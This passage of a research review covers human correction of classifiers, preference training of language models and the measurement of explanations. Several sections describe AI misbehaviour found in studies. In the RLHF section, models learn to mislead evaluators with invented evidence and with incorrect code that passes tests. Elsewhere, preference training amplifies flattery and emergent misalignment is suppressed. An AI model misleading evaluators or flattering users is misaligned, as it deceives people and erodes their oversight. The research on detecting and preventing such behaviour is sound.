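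Two further experiments used text, with 144 crowdworkers in one and 94 computer science students in the other. A real classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had counted most. Some participants could replace these words with their own choices. Honeycutt and colleagues had given the classifier flaws for participants to find. For example, they had made it treat "hardware" as a history word. They had also trained it on only the first 70% of each textbook, so it didn't know words that appeared only in later chapters.

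None of the corrections changed the classifier, but people's estimates of its accuracy rose between the first round and the last, whether they edited the words, corrected only the answers, or gave no feedback. In the first experiment, estimates had fallen over the rounds in all groups, so people in both experiments saw a trend that did not exist.

Honeycutt and colleagues think subjectivity explains the difference. A face is either in the box or not, so every error is obvious and memorable, whereas the five most important words in a passage are partly a matter of opinion. People may have gradually accepted the classifier's reasoning and mistaken this for improvement in the classifier. That is plausible, but the text experiments also used different material, fewer cases per round and explanations in words, any of which could have contributed. Whatever the cause, a radiologist's impression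 that her corrections are improving a model is poor evidence that they are.

### Does the order of mistakes matter?

Popordanoska and colleagues argued that a learner can mislead its teacher through its choice of questions. A teacher's first impressions may also distort her later corrections. An earlier study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system perform well at first came to rely on it too much, but the people in that study had no way to correct the system.

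In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) studied 713 people who could correct a program's explanations. Each blurred photograph contained a face, and a box supposedly showed which part of the image had led the program to detect the face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The program didn't exist, so the researchers could decide exactly when it would make mistakes.

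In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed the same 40 images, on which 60% of the boxes were right. Some people saw most of the wrong boxes early, some saw most of them late, and the rest saw them evenly spread. In the second experiment, 354 people completed a first session in which 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right. After a supposed update, everyone completed the same second session.

The order made little difference. On average, people's final boxes covered 75% to 76% of the face in the three groups of the first experiment, and 78% in all three groups in the second session of the other experiment. The clearest effect was on difficult images where the program had drawn the box wrongly. On these, the final boxes of people who had met most of the errors early overlapped the program's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. The groups did not differ in how they rated the program's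 accuracy and trustworthiness.

The difficulty of the image mattered far more. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the face on easy images but only 62% on difficult ones. Simulated teachers with perfect outlines leave out this error, which is likely to be worst where a model most needs help. People also did better when the program's box was right (80%) than when it was wrong (69%), but this doesn't show that wrong boxes misled them. Confirming a perfect box earns a perfect score, while a box moved by hand in six seconds will usually be slightly off.

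Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to explanatory interactive learning. They also cite a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues as evidence that ordinary people can quickly adapt a message filter to their needs in this way. But their own results don't remove the concern of Popordanoska and colleagues, because everyone in the first experiment eventually saw all the program's mistakes, in different orders, whereas a learner that picks its own questions may never reveal some of them.

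### Did the correction help?

The systems in those experiments didn't respond to feedback. A system that does can get worse, because a correction that makes sense in one situation may have bad effects in another. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell when this happens. They analysed results from 280 people who trained an agent to move around a small grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step.

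In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent on one board and pointed out better actions. This produced a list D of situations s and preferred actions a. The program then compared a few agents that the researchers had trained beforehand and picked the one with the highest value of

Agree(π) = Σ_(s,a)∈D 1[π(s) = a],

which is the number of corrections that agent π would follow. Whether the new agent is better depends on something else, its expected total reward

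V(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)],

where R is the reward for each step and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. An agent can follow every correction on one board and still earn less elsewhere.

In one group, the program adopted every new agent automatically. In 74% of cases, the new agent scored higher on the board the person had corrected, but its average over 18 different boards was higher in only 65%. About a third of the updates therefore brought no general improvement, even though people knew the scoring rules and could easily see bad moves.

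The other participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. Solomon and colleagues call this last demonstration "salient contrast".

People who saw the corrected board were best at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. But when the new agent was no better on average, they made the right choice only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw the contrasting board. So they accepted most of the updates that didn't help in general, although the researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. Watching the agent on the corrected board is like retesting the knee classifier on the films that the radiologist corrected.

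The contrasting boards also led people to better agents. After five rounds, their agents scored 9.8 on average, compared with 9.0 for people who saw random boards and 8.1 where the program adopted every update. But people's satisfaction with the demonstrations didn't differ significantly between the three groups. People who saw the corrected board gave higher ratings than those who saw the contrasting one when asked whether the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. They were probably right, since the corrected board shows the effect of a correction most directly, but it doesn't show whether to keep the new agent.

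The program found the contrasting boards by comparing the two agents' scores, which required access to the reward that the person cared about. A system with that access could reject the worse agent without asking anyone. If only the user knows what she wants, the program would have to look for boards on which the agents behave differently, whatever their scores. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work that selects demonstrations by disagreement in this way, but their experiment didn't test it. The experiment also provides little evidence about agents that learn directly from corrections, because each new agent came from a ready-made set.

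### Rewriting the explanation

In another approach, the explanation is a set of rules that the user can rewrite, and the model changes to match. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CoExplain, which summarises a neural network as a decision tree and turns the user's edited tree back into an equivalent network. If the user asks, it also suggests improvements, such as a different cut-off for cholesterol or a new order of questions.

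Their experiment built a distribution shift into each of three tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. They divided each data set into two parts with different distributions. The network learned from one part. The participants received a guideline rule that came from the other part, to serve as their background knowledge. Of the 43 participants, 15 could only read the network's rules, 14 could rewrite the rules by hand, and 14 could also ask for suggestions. The table gives the results averaged over the three tasks:

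| Measure | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' success in predicting the model's output, rules hidden | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| The same, rules visible | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| Model's accuracy on the network's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the data behind the guideline rule | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

People who had edited the rules were much better at predicting what the model would do. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the benefit of producing something instead of only reading it. But the people who could edit were predicting a different model from the other group, one that contained their own rules. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The result shows that people understand a model they have helped to write, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that editing would help them understand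 a model that someone else had trained.

Judged only on its original data, editing by hand was a disaster, since the model lost 19 points. On the other data, it gained 22. Suppose a share λ of the model's future cases resembles the data behind the guideline rule and the rest resembles the original data. Editing by hand then changes the model's expected accuracy by

21.9λ − 19.1(1 − λ)

percentage points. This is positive if λ is above about 0.47. With suggestions, the model lost 9.0 points on the original data and gained 26.2 on the other, so editing pays off once λ is above about 0.26. A test on the original data alone would have rejected both sets of edits, whatever the model's future.

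These gains call for some caution. Averaged over the tasks, the difference between the three groups on the guideline data was not statistically significant. The participants also started from a rule extracted from that same data, so the researchers assumed that users' knowledge fits the new environment. If the participants had started from a mistaken belief, they would have built it into the model just as efficiently with the same tool.

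Some of their comments suggest that this could happen. In a preliminary study, 14 people wrote rules while an indicator showed how accurate the rules were. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One participant felt that she used less logic the more she focused on accuracy. But participants often didn't know where to set a cut-off and wanted help with the numbers. It therefore seems reasonable for people to say which features matter and for the numbers to come from the data, as long as the people are right about the features. In the main study, suggestions cut the average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4.

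### What crowdworkers and short tasks cannot show

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task. Liu and colleagues' crowdworkers, when unaided, were right about 60% of the time on older defendants, compared with 50% for guessing, so they knew little that could help them correct a model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judges might have done better, although judges also find such predictions hard. A radiologist has the knowledge that the knee classifier lacks, but she may also be more willing to overrule it when it is right. A hospital can't learn from experiments with crowdworkers which of these effects would be larger.

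The models in these experiments also made mistakes much more often than a system that people rely on would. Honeycutt and colleagues' system was wrong on 20% of cases, Pesenti and colleagues' boxes on 40%, and Liu and colleagues' pretrial model on about 45% of younger defendants. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of films, someone who reviews 20 of them has only a one-in-three chance of seeing any mistake. Short experiments with frequent errors show how people react to repeated mistakes, but not whether they stay alert for rare ones, which is harder and is what a working doctor would have to do.

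Habits also take time to form. Liu and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and even Solomon and colleagues' participants took only about 25. In Liu and colleagues' pilot study, one student tried the interactive tool on the first few examples and then felt they knew the model well enough to do without it. Over several months, users might learn a model's weak points so well that they no longer need explanations, or they might stop reading the explanations and fail to notice when the model changes.

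Short tasks also make it hard to include real learning. In Peng and colleagues' study, users diagnosed the robot's failures, but a program stood in for them during the repair. The corrections in Honeycutt's and Pesenti's studies did not change the models, and those in Solomon's study selected among finished agents. Chen and colleagues' participants did change their models, but they had received a rule for the new data in advance. A full test of the knee classifier would need radiologists who don't know about the stamp, a network that retrains on their corrections over many weeks, and labelled films from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

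## Language models trained on human preferences

A person who picks the better of two answers from a language model is teaching it, but she conveys much less than a radiologist who corrects a classifier. Her choice carries at most one bit of information. If the answers differ in ten ways, such as accuracy, length, warmth and bold type, her reasons could be any of 1,023 combinations of those differences. In explanatory interactive learning, she could mark the bold type as irrelevant and leave the rest. Ordinary preference training has no such step, and it reduces her reasons and everyone else's to one number, the reward.

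### How a slight preference grows

Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. In the usual statistical model of human preferences, the log-odds that people prefer answer a to answer b equal r(x, a) − r(x, b). If people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, flattery adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the reward.

Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, they maximise

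E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where D_KL measures how far the two models' output probabilities differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the known solution to this problem:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

In other words, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the extra reward of 0.2 for flattery multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 7.4. A model that flattered its users 10% of the time before training would do so about 45% of the time afterwards, although people preferred flattery only slightly. With a stronger penalty of β = 1, the figure would be 12%. Real training only approximates the formula, but it changes the model's behavior in the same direction.

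Bhalla and colleagues then divide the reward among concepts. Let c_i(x, y) be a classifier's score for how clearly an answer shows concept i, such as honesty or politeness. If the concepts are statistically independent, then

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ_i log c_i(x, y) + K(x),

where K(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. Nothing in this sum separates the concepts that developers wanted to reward from the others. If careful answers in the data also tend to contain tables, the reward may include a term for tables even though nobody cares about them. The tables are then a shortcut, like the stamp on the knee films.

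### Reading the lessons before training

Developers often discover that their preference data favours tables only when the finished model fills its answers with them. Bhalla and colleagues look for such preferences in the data before training. They studied Dolci, an open collection of post-training data associated with the Olmo 3 language models. Each preference example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers, then trained it on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation, which uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model.

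To find candidate concepts before this second stage, they ran the texts through a sparse autoencoder. A single direction in its dictionary is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped directions that tend to be active together. For a group of prompts k and a response concept m, they computed

Δ_km = mean of u_im over pairs in group k − mean of u_im over all other pairs,

where u_im measures how much more strongly concept m appears in the chosen answer of pair i than in the rejected one. A large positive value suggests that the data will teach the model to show concept m when it gets prompts of kind k.

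Both parts of the formula are needed. Chosen answers may be longer than rejected ones, and longer answers contain more of almost everything, so a plain average would flag many harmless concepts. Grouping the prompts also matters, because a higher rate of refusals among chosen answers could mean that the data reward refusing dangerous requests, which is probably what the developers want, or refusing ordinary requests for advice.

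A user sees the strongest combinations, with sample prompts and a short description written by another language model, and decides which of them the model may learn. In these experiments, the researchers made the decisions themselves. A second view of the data instead starts from a response concept and lists the parts of the data set that favour or disfavour it.

The view that starts from response concepts predicted how much each concept would change during training with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The view that starts from prompts reached 0.58, partly because many of its groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data. Bhalla and colleagues measured these changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

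They did check one prediction on outside tests. The method had flagged pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and after preference training the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was an improvement. Less common behaviors that the model could learn from the data included giving flattering replies to speculative physics questions, writing fan fiction about questionable subjects, and recognizing questions from well-known benchmarks. The model also learned to add links to answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented.

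### Four ways to keep a trait out

A user who has found an unwanted lesson still has to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four interventions, which they regard as different ways of cancelling one term in the sum. For flattery, they would work like this:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or just the words, in which flattery seems to account for the preference.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to flatter the user to the training prompts and drops it after training. The instruction already accounts for the flattery, so the model has less reason to adopt it as a general habit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a single added system prompt can be enough to reduce unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.
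- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards flattery during training, for the same reason, and stops afterwards.
- Reward shaping subtracts a flattery score s(x, y) from the reward, so that r′ = r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

In the earlier example, subtracting 0.2 from the reward of flattering answers would leave flattery at its original 10%, and subtracting 0.3 would reduce it to about 4%. Filtering can only remove reward that came from the data, so even perfect filtering could not reduce flattery below 10%.

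To test the interventions, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in the data: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of bringing up goblins. For 5% of the fine-tuning prompts, they rewrote the example answers to show the trait. For 5% of the preference prompts, they generated new pairs in which only the chosen answer showed it. Although this share was small, the model trained to mention goblins did so in half of its answers on one collection of benchmark tasks.

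All four interventions could reduce the planted traits substantially, though filtering was less reliable for the broad ones. The researchers filtered individual words, which works better for mentions of goblins than for cheerfulness, because no particular words make an answer cheerful. They didn't filter whole examples because removing the altered ones would have restored the ordinary data. They knew each trait in advance and had made separate sample answers to locate its direction in the activations. The test therefore shows that developers can suppress a trait they already know about, but not whether they would discover it themselves.

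### Traits that come with others

Real preference data was harder to correct. Preference training on Dolci made the model use more bold type, tables, emojis, dashes and horizontal lines. A program can count these exactly, so Bhalla and colleagues used them to compare many versions of the interventions. Reward shaping and the filtering of individual words worked best overall, usually with little loss of accuracy on general benchmarks.

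But corrections that targeted only one kind of formatting usually made the others rarer too. A probe trained to detect bold type, for instance, may instead detect heavy formatting in general. Corrections based on sparse autoencoders affected the other kinds of formatting less, probably because the autoencoders split style into narrower concepts, but these corrections also removed less formatting overall. Earlier comparisons found that plain probes usually generalised better than sparse autoencoders, so the autoencoders' advantage here is precision.

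Reward shaping was also the best way to restore refusals. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only intervention that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers left it out of the reported results. Activation steering at first weakened the direction it was meant to strengthen. It worked better when they applied it to the rejected answers, which contained the refusals that the data trained the model to avoid.

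The hardest cases were the four rare lessons about physics, fan fiction, benchmarks and links. Even the best intervention for each produced a statistically reliable improvement only for the invented links. For the fan fiction, the researchers searched the preference pairs for telltale patterns and deleted the matches, but preference training still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, so the behaviour was already part of π₀ in the formula. Other preference pairs that reward related writing could then make it more common, even if every offending pair were removed.

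The results for flattery were similar. The model already scored high on sycophancy tests before preference training, and reward shaping only brought it back to about that level. Raising λ further lowered general accuracy without making the model less sycophantic. Yet the same technique easily made a model more playful. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that an intervention needs a clear signal for the trait in the data, and that treating concepts as independent is too simple. Even if an engineer knows that a model learns flattery about physics from a data set, they may be unable to remove the flattery without affecting politeness or agreement in general.

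### Removing a concept or supplying it

The same approach works when developers fine-tune a model on example answers instead of preferences. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) is meant to change how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs without examples of those inputs.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Inoculation Adapters*. Developers fine-tune the model once and find the main directions in which its activations have changed. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out the directions that represent an unwanted concept. The developers then repeat the fine-tuning, and at certain layers they replace each activation vector h by

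h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. This deletes the concept from the computation during training. Afterwards they switch the deletion off. The person's part resembles that of the radiologist who strikes out the corner of a film, except that she strikes out a direction inside the model.

The persona vector method of Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) needs only a description of a trait. A program writes instructions to show the trait and instructions to show its opposite, then collects the model's answers to both. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, developers can use v to monitor the trait or to suppress it in a finished model. They can also add αv to the activations during fine-tuning, a technique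 called preventative steering.

Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait during training and concept ablation deletes it, but both can serve to keep the model from learning it. Suppose fitting the training data requires an activation of 3 along the unwanted direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the 3 itself. In preventative steering, the added vector supplies the 3, so the model has nothing to learn and stays at 0 once developers remove the vector. In concept ablation, the deletion blocks the 3 whatever the model does, so learning to produce it would not improve the fit. Training with concept ablation must therefore fit the data through other directions, and the model may learn either what was intended or another form of the unwanted trait.

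Riché and colleagues compared the two techniques in nine experiments whose training data taught one desired and one undesired trait together. In one, the model learned from reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The desired trait was answering in French, and the undesired trait was emergent misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful answers that such narrow training can produce. The researchers tested for misalignment by having the model answer each of 48 questions ten times.

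On average, preventative steering balanced keeping the desired trait and suppressing the undesired one better than concept ablation did. In three experiments, instructions could hardly get the model to show the undesired trait, such as writing hate speech. Preventative steering worked in two of these, while concept ablation did only slightly better than inoculation prompting, one of the weakest methods there. The uncertainty was large, and the comparison may be unfair to concept ablation. Riché and colleagues changed how concept ablation finds its directions, and in four experiments they used the best of three steering vectors but report no such choice for concept ablation. They were also testing their own competing method, which trains a small removable add-on to produce the unwanted trait. That method did better on average than the others, also with wide uncertainty.

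They also found that a trait suppressed by inoculation prompting often returned when a later prompt shared words with the training instruction or had a similar form, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The training had apparently tied the trait to a kind of prompt instead of removing it, so a test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the trait.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, give more exact figures for a related technique. They tested directions from a sparse autoencoder and chose 20 for which pushing the original model one way made it misbehave and pushing a misaligned model the other way improved it. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for moving along these directions towards misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated test prompts from 0% to 40%. A moderate penalty reduced this to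 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent.

The 20 directions also worked for five other kinds of harmful training data, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. On average across six kinds, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better trade-off than with preventative steering or inoculation prompting. Blocking random directions instead, or the ones that had changed most, helped little or only partly.

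These results came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, the misaligned answers gradually came back despite the penalty. They searched again and found other directions in the same layer that could produce such answers, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. A list of forbidden concepts can therefore become incomplete as a model keeps learning, even if it was right at first.

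### Concepts with names from the start

All of these techniques look for concepts in a model that developers trained without specifying any. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead built concepts into the model. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with them, and trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to use them.

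The design extends the concept bottleneck that Koh and colleagues used for knee films. Just before the output, the model expresses its activations as a sum of named concepts and a remainder. In simplified form, the score for the next word y is

ℓ_y = Σ_k a_k (e_k · w_y) + u · w_y,

where a_k is the strength of concept k, e_k is its direction, w_y contains the output weights for the word, and u is the part that no named concept covers. The contribution of each concept to the score is therefore exact, whereas a heat map or a probe only estimates what a model relies on. A developer can turn a concept up or down in the finished model without retraining it.

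Only the last step is exact. As in the knee model, a concept may not track what its name suggests, so the "medical advice" concept could respond to something else. The remainder u has no names. The concepts also come from a library of documents, so a behavior that first appears in preference training may not match any of them.

Adding the concepts seems to reduce capability only modestly. The loss was small and did not grow with scale over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Since the models differ in both computation and design, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the concepts alone.

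### When approval is the reward

Removing flattery or excessive formatting doesn't fix a more basic problem. If people can't tell which answer is correct, the reward favours the answers they find convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in language models with about 7 billion parameters, which are now several generations old.

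In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. In the other, it had to write a program. The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

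| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the second reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as before, so they hadn't become careless.

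After training, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, training had made the arguments more plausible, but nothing in the reward made them more faithful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that a model's written reasoning has also become a less dependable explanation of its behaviour.

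Looking inside the models didn't solve the problem either. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write bad programs, and a type of probe detected those programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried the same type of probe on their own model, it did little better than guessing. Success with planted faults, such as the goblins in Dolci, may likewise be poor evidence that a method can find faults that arise in ordinary training.

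When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This method requires known correct answers, which developers often don't have. The later GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, shows that approval can also mislead a company with many more evaluators. Developers who inspect the preference data might at least find that people favour answers with precise statistics, and could then stop rewarding the use of such statistics. But real statistics make an answer better, so somebody would still have to check which ones are real.

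## How to measure explanations when data shift and models keep learning

Researchers usually score an explanation by comparing it with the reasons people give, by deleting the parts of the input it highlights, or by asking users to rate it. Each measure has faults even for a frozen model on familiar data, and some of these faults get worse when the data shift.

### Human reasons and user ratings

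To measure agreement with human reasons, researchers can have a radiologist outline the evidence on each knee film and calculate how much the heat map overlaps with the outline. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because it assumes that the model relies on the same evidence as people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection and cites earlier work in which such scores did not correlate with how well explanations helped people make decisions.

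Ratings measure opinions, and people in the experiments described earlier often liked explanations that didn't improve their decisions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that ratings may depend on who answers and how researchers phrase the questions. They would measure what people can do with an explanation and keep ratings as a supplement. For example, people could try to predict an agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or find a change to the scene that would make it act differently.

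Each of these tasks has problems. The next action may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. Picking the goal would suit a case like CoinRun, where "reach the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour in training, but the choice is only meaningful if researchers have several trained agents with different goals. An explanation that states the answer would also get a perfect score.

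### Deletion creates a shift of its own

Deletion tests check whether the highlighted parts matter to the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two common versions. Let ŷ be the model's answer to input x, x_keep the input with only the highlighted parts left, and x_drop the input without them. Then

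sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x_keep)

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x_drop).

A good explanation should score low on sufficiency, because the highlighted parts alone keep the model confident, and high on comprehensiveness.

The deleted parts have to be replaced with something, such as a grey square over the corner of the film. The classifier has never seen a film with a grey square, so its output may change because the film looks strange, even if it never used the stamp. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and about five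 sixths of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by the importance an explanation method assigns them, replaces the top share with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the result. The further accuracy falls, the better the explanation method scores. They compared each method with a random ranking and with an edge-detecting filter, neither of which depends on the model. Three standard methods, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a heat map, did much better.

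Retraining removes one problem but introduces another, because the retrained network is not the one that the explanation describes. Suppose a radiologist has corrected the knee classifier so that it relies on the joint. As before, the joint matches the label on 90% of the clinic's films and the stamp on 95%. A faithful map highlights the joint. If researchers delete the joint and retrain, the new network learns the stamp and is right 95% of the time. If they follow a false map and delete the stamp, the new network learns the joint and is right 90% of the time. ROAR therefore prefers the false map. (Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can hide a drop, and delete several different shares of the pixels for that reason. Here the false map would still win until the deletions reached both clues.)

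### Better scores from blurring

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, proved that this can happen in general. Let A be a heat map, Z the information about the model, and Ã a version of the map that someone has altered without access to the model or the data. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

where I measures shared information and X is the input. The alteration can't add information about the model, but it can still improve the ROAR score.

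In one test, blurring heat maps improved their average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, and another simple filter did so in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR, had the same problem. Many of the individual improvements were small, but the pattern was consistent.

The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. Deleting half the pixels of a bird photograph at random leaves most of the bird visible, and networks retrained on such images were 71% accurate. Accuracy was only 28% when the deleted pixels formed a randomly placed rectangle of the same area. Neither deletion used any information about a model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the maps may also explain part of those methods' lead.

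### Training the model for the deletion test

Hase and colleagues instead object that a model's response to a strange input depends on accidents, such as its random starting values. Suppose a language model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a test replaces the word with a blank marker. The model never saw a lone marker in training, so its answer depends on those accidents. They point out that the cause of a drop in confidence is still clear for one particular trained model, since only the input changed. But people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and a score that depends on accidents doesn't measure that.

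One proposal is to include incomplete inputs in training by adding to each batch a copy of every example with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six text collections, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete inputs.

Training models on incomplete inputs changed their explanation scores considerably. One simple method, random search, tries many random selections of words and keeps the best-scoring one. On a set of yes-or-no questions, its comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues think that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs because some selections push the model's confidence to an extreme. Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so a method can score well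 by optimising directly for the score.

Unlike ROAR, this method tests the model that people will use. But the developers have to plan for it before training, so it can't help an engineer who receives a finished classifier. And incomplete versions of the clinic's films would still differ from incomplete films at another hospital.

### Deletion scores on unfamiliar data

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that explanations often scored better after a shift, though they had expected them to score worse. They trained BERT classifiers on one collection of reviews and applied five attribution methods to reviews from that collection and two others.

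The following scores are for classifiers trained on Yelp reviews. They use a version of sufficiency in which higher is better, and the method is the study's best one, which multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients:

| Test reviews | Best method | Random highlighting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Short film reviews (unfamiliar) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

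The method's score rose by 0.13, but random highlighting improved even more, and the method's advantage over it fell by more than half. The higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that the explanations became more faithful. In other cases, random highlighting beat some of the methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random highlighting there. Their best method always did, and in some tests its advantage grew after the shift.

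Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* that explanation scores for images fell under data shift. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, heat maps sometimes highlighted tree branches even when the network named the animal correctly. Such a map may be accurate, since the network may be using the branches. A change in the deletion score alone can't show whether the explanation got worse, the model started to rely on other evidence, or the model just responds differently to deletion.

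### Predicting the model on shifted inputs

If an explanation shows which rule a model follows, someone who has studied it should be able to predict the model's output on new inputs. This is called simulatability. Colin and colleagues tested it with 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones, and repeated this twice with other images. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, since a map could give away the answer. Other participants saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model. Each person was in only one group. The measure of usefulness after K examples was

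Utility-K = P(h_K(x) = f(x)) / P(h_0(x) = f(x)),

where f is the model, h_K is a person who studied with explanations, and h_0 is a person who studied without them.

One model told huskies from wolves by the background. After the last session, people correctly predicted its answers 63% of the time without maps, 61% with the uninformative maps, and 84% with Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from a late layer of the network. Some methods also helped people predict how a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves. None helped with a network that often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail there because they show where the evidence is but not what it is, and the important parts of the two foxes look alike.

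Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. This is good evidence that deletion scores can't replace tests with people. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter, because deletion scores are a poor measure of faithfulness and the comparison covered only six methods and three tasks.

The open setting calls for the same test on shifted inputs. If h_E is a person who studied the explanations and q is the new distribution, the gain is

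P_q(h_E(x) = f(x)) − P_q(h_0(x) = f(x)).

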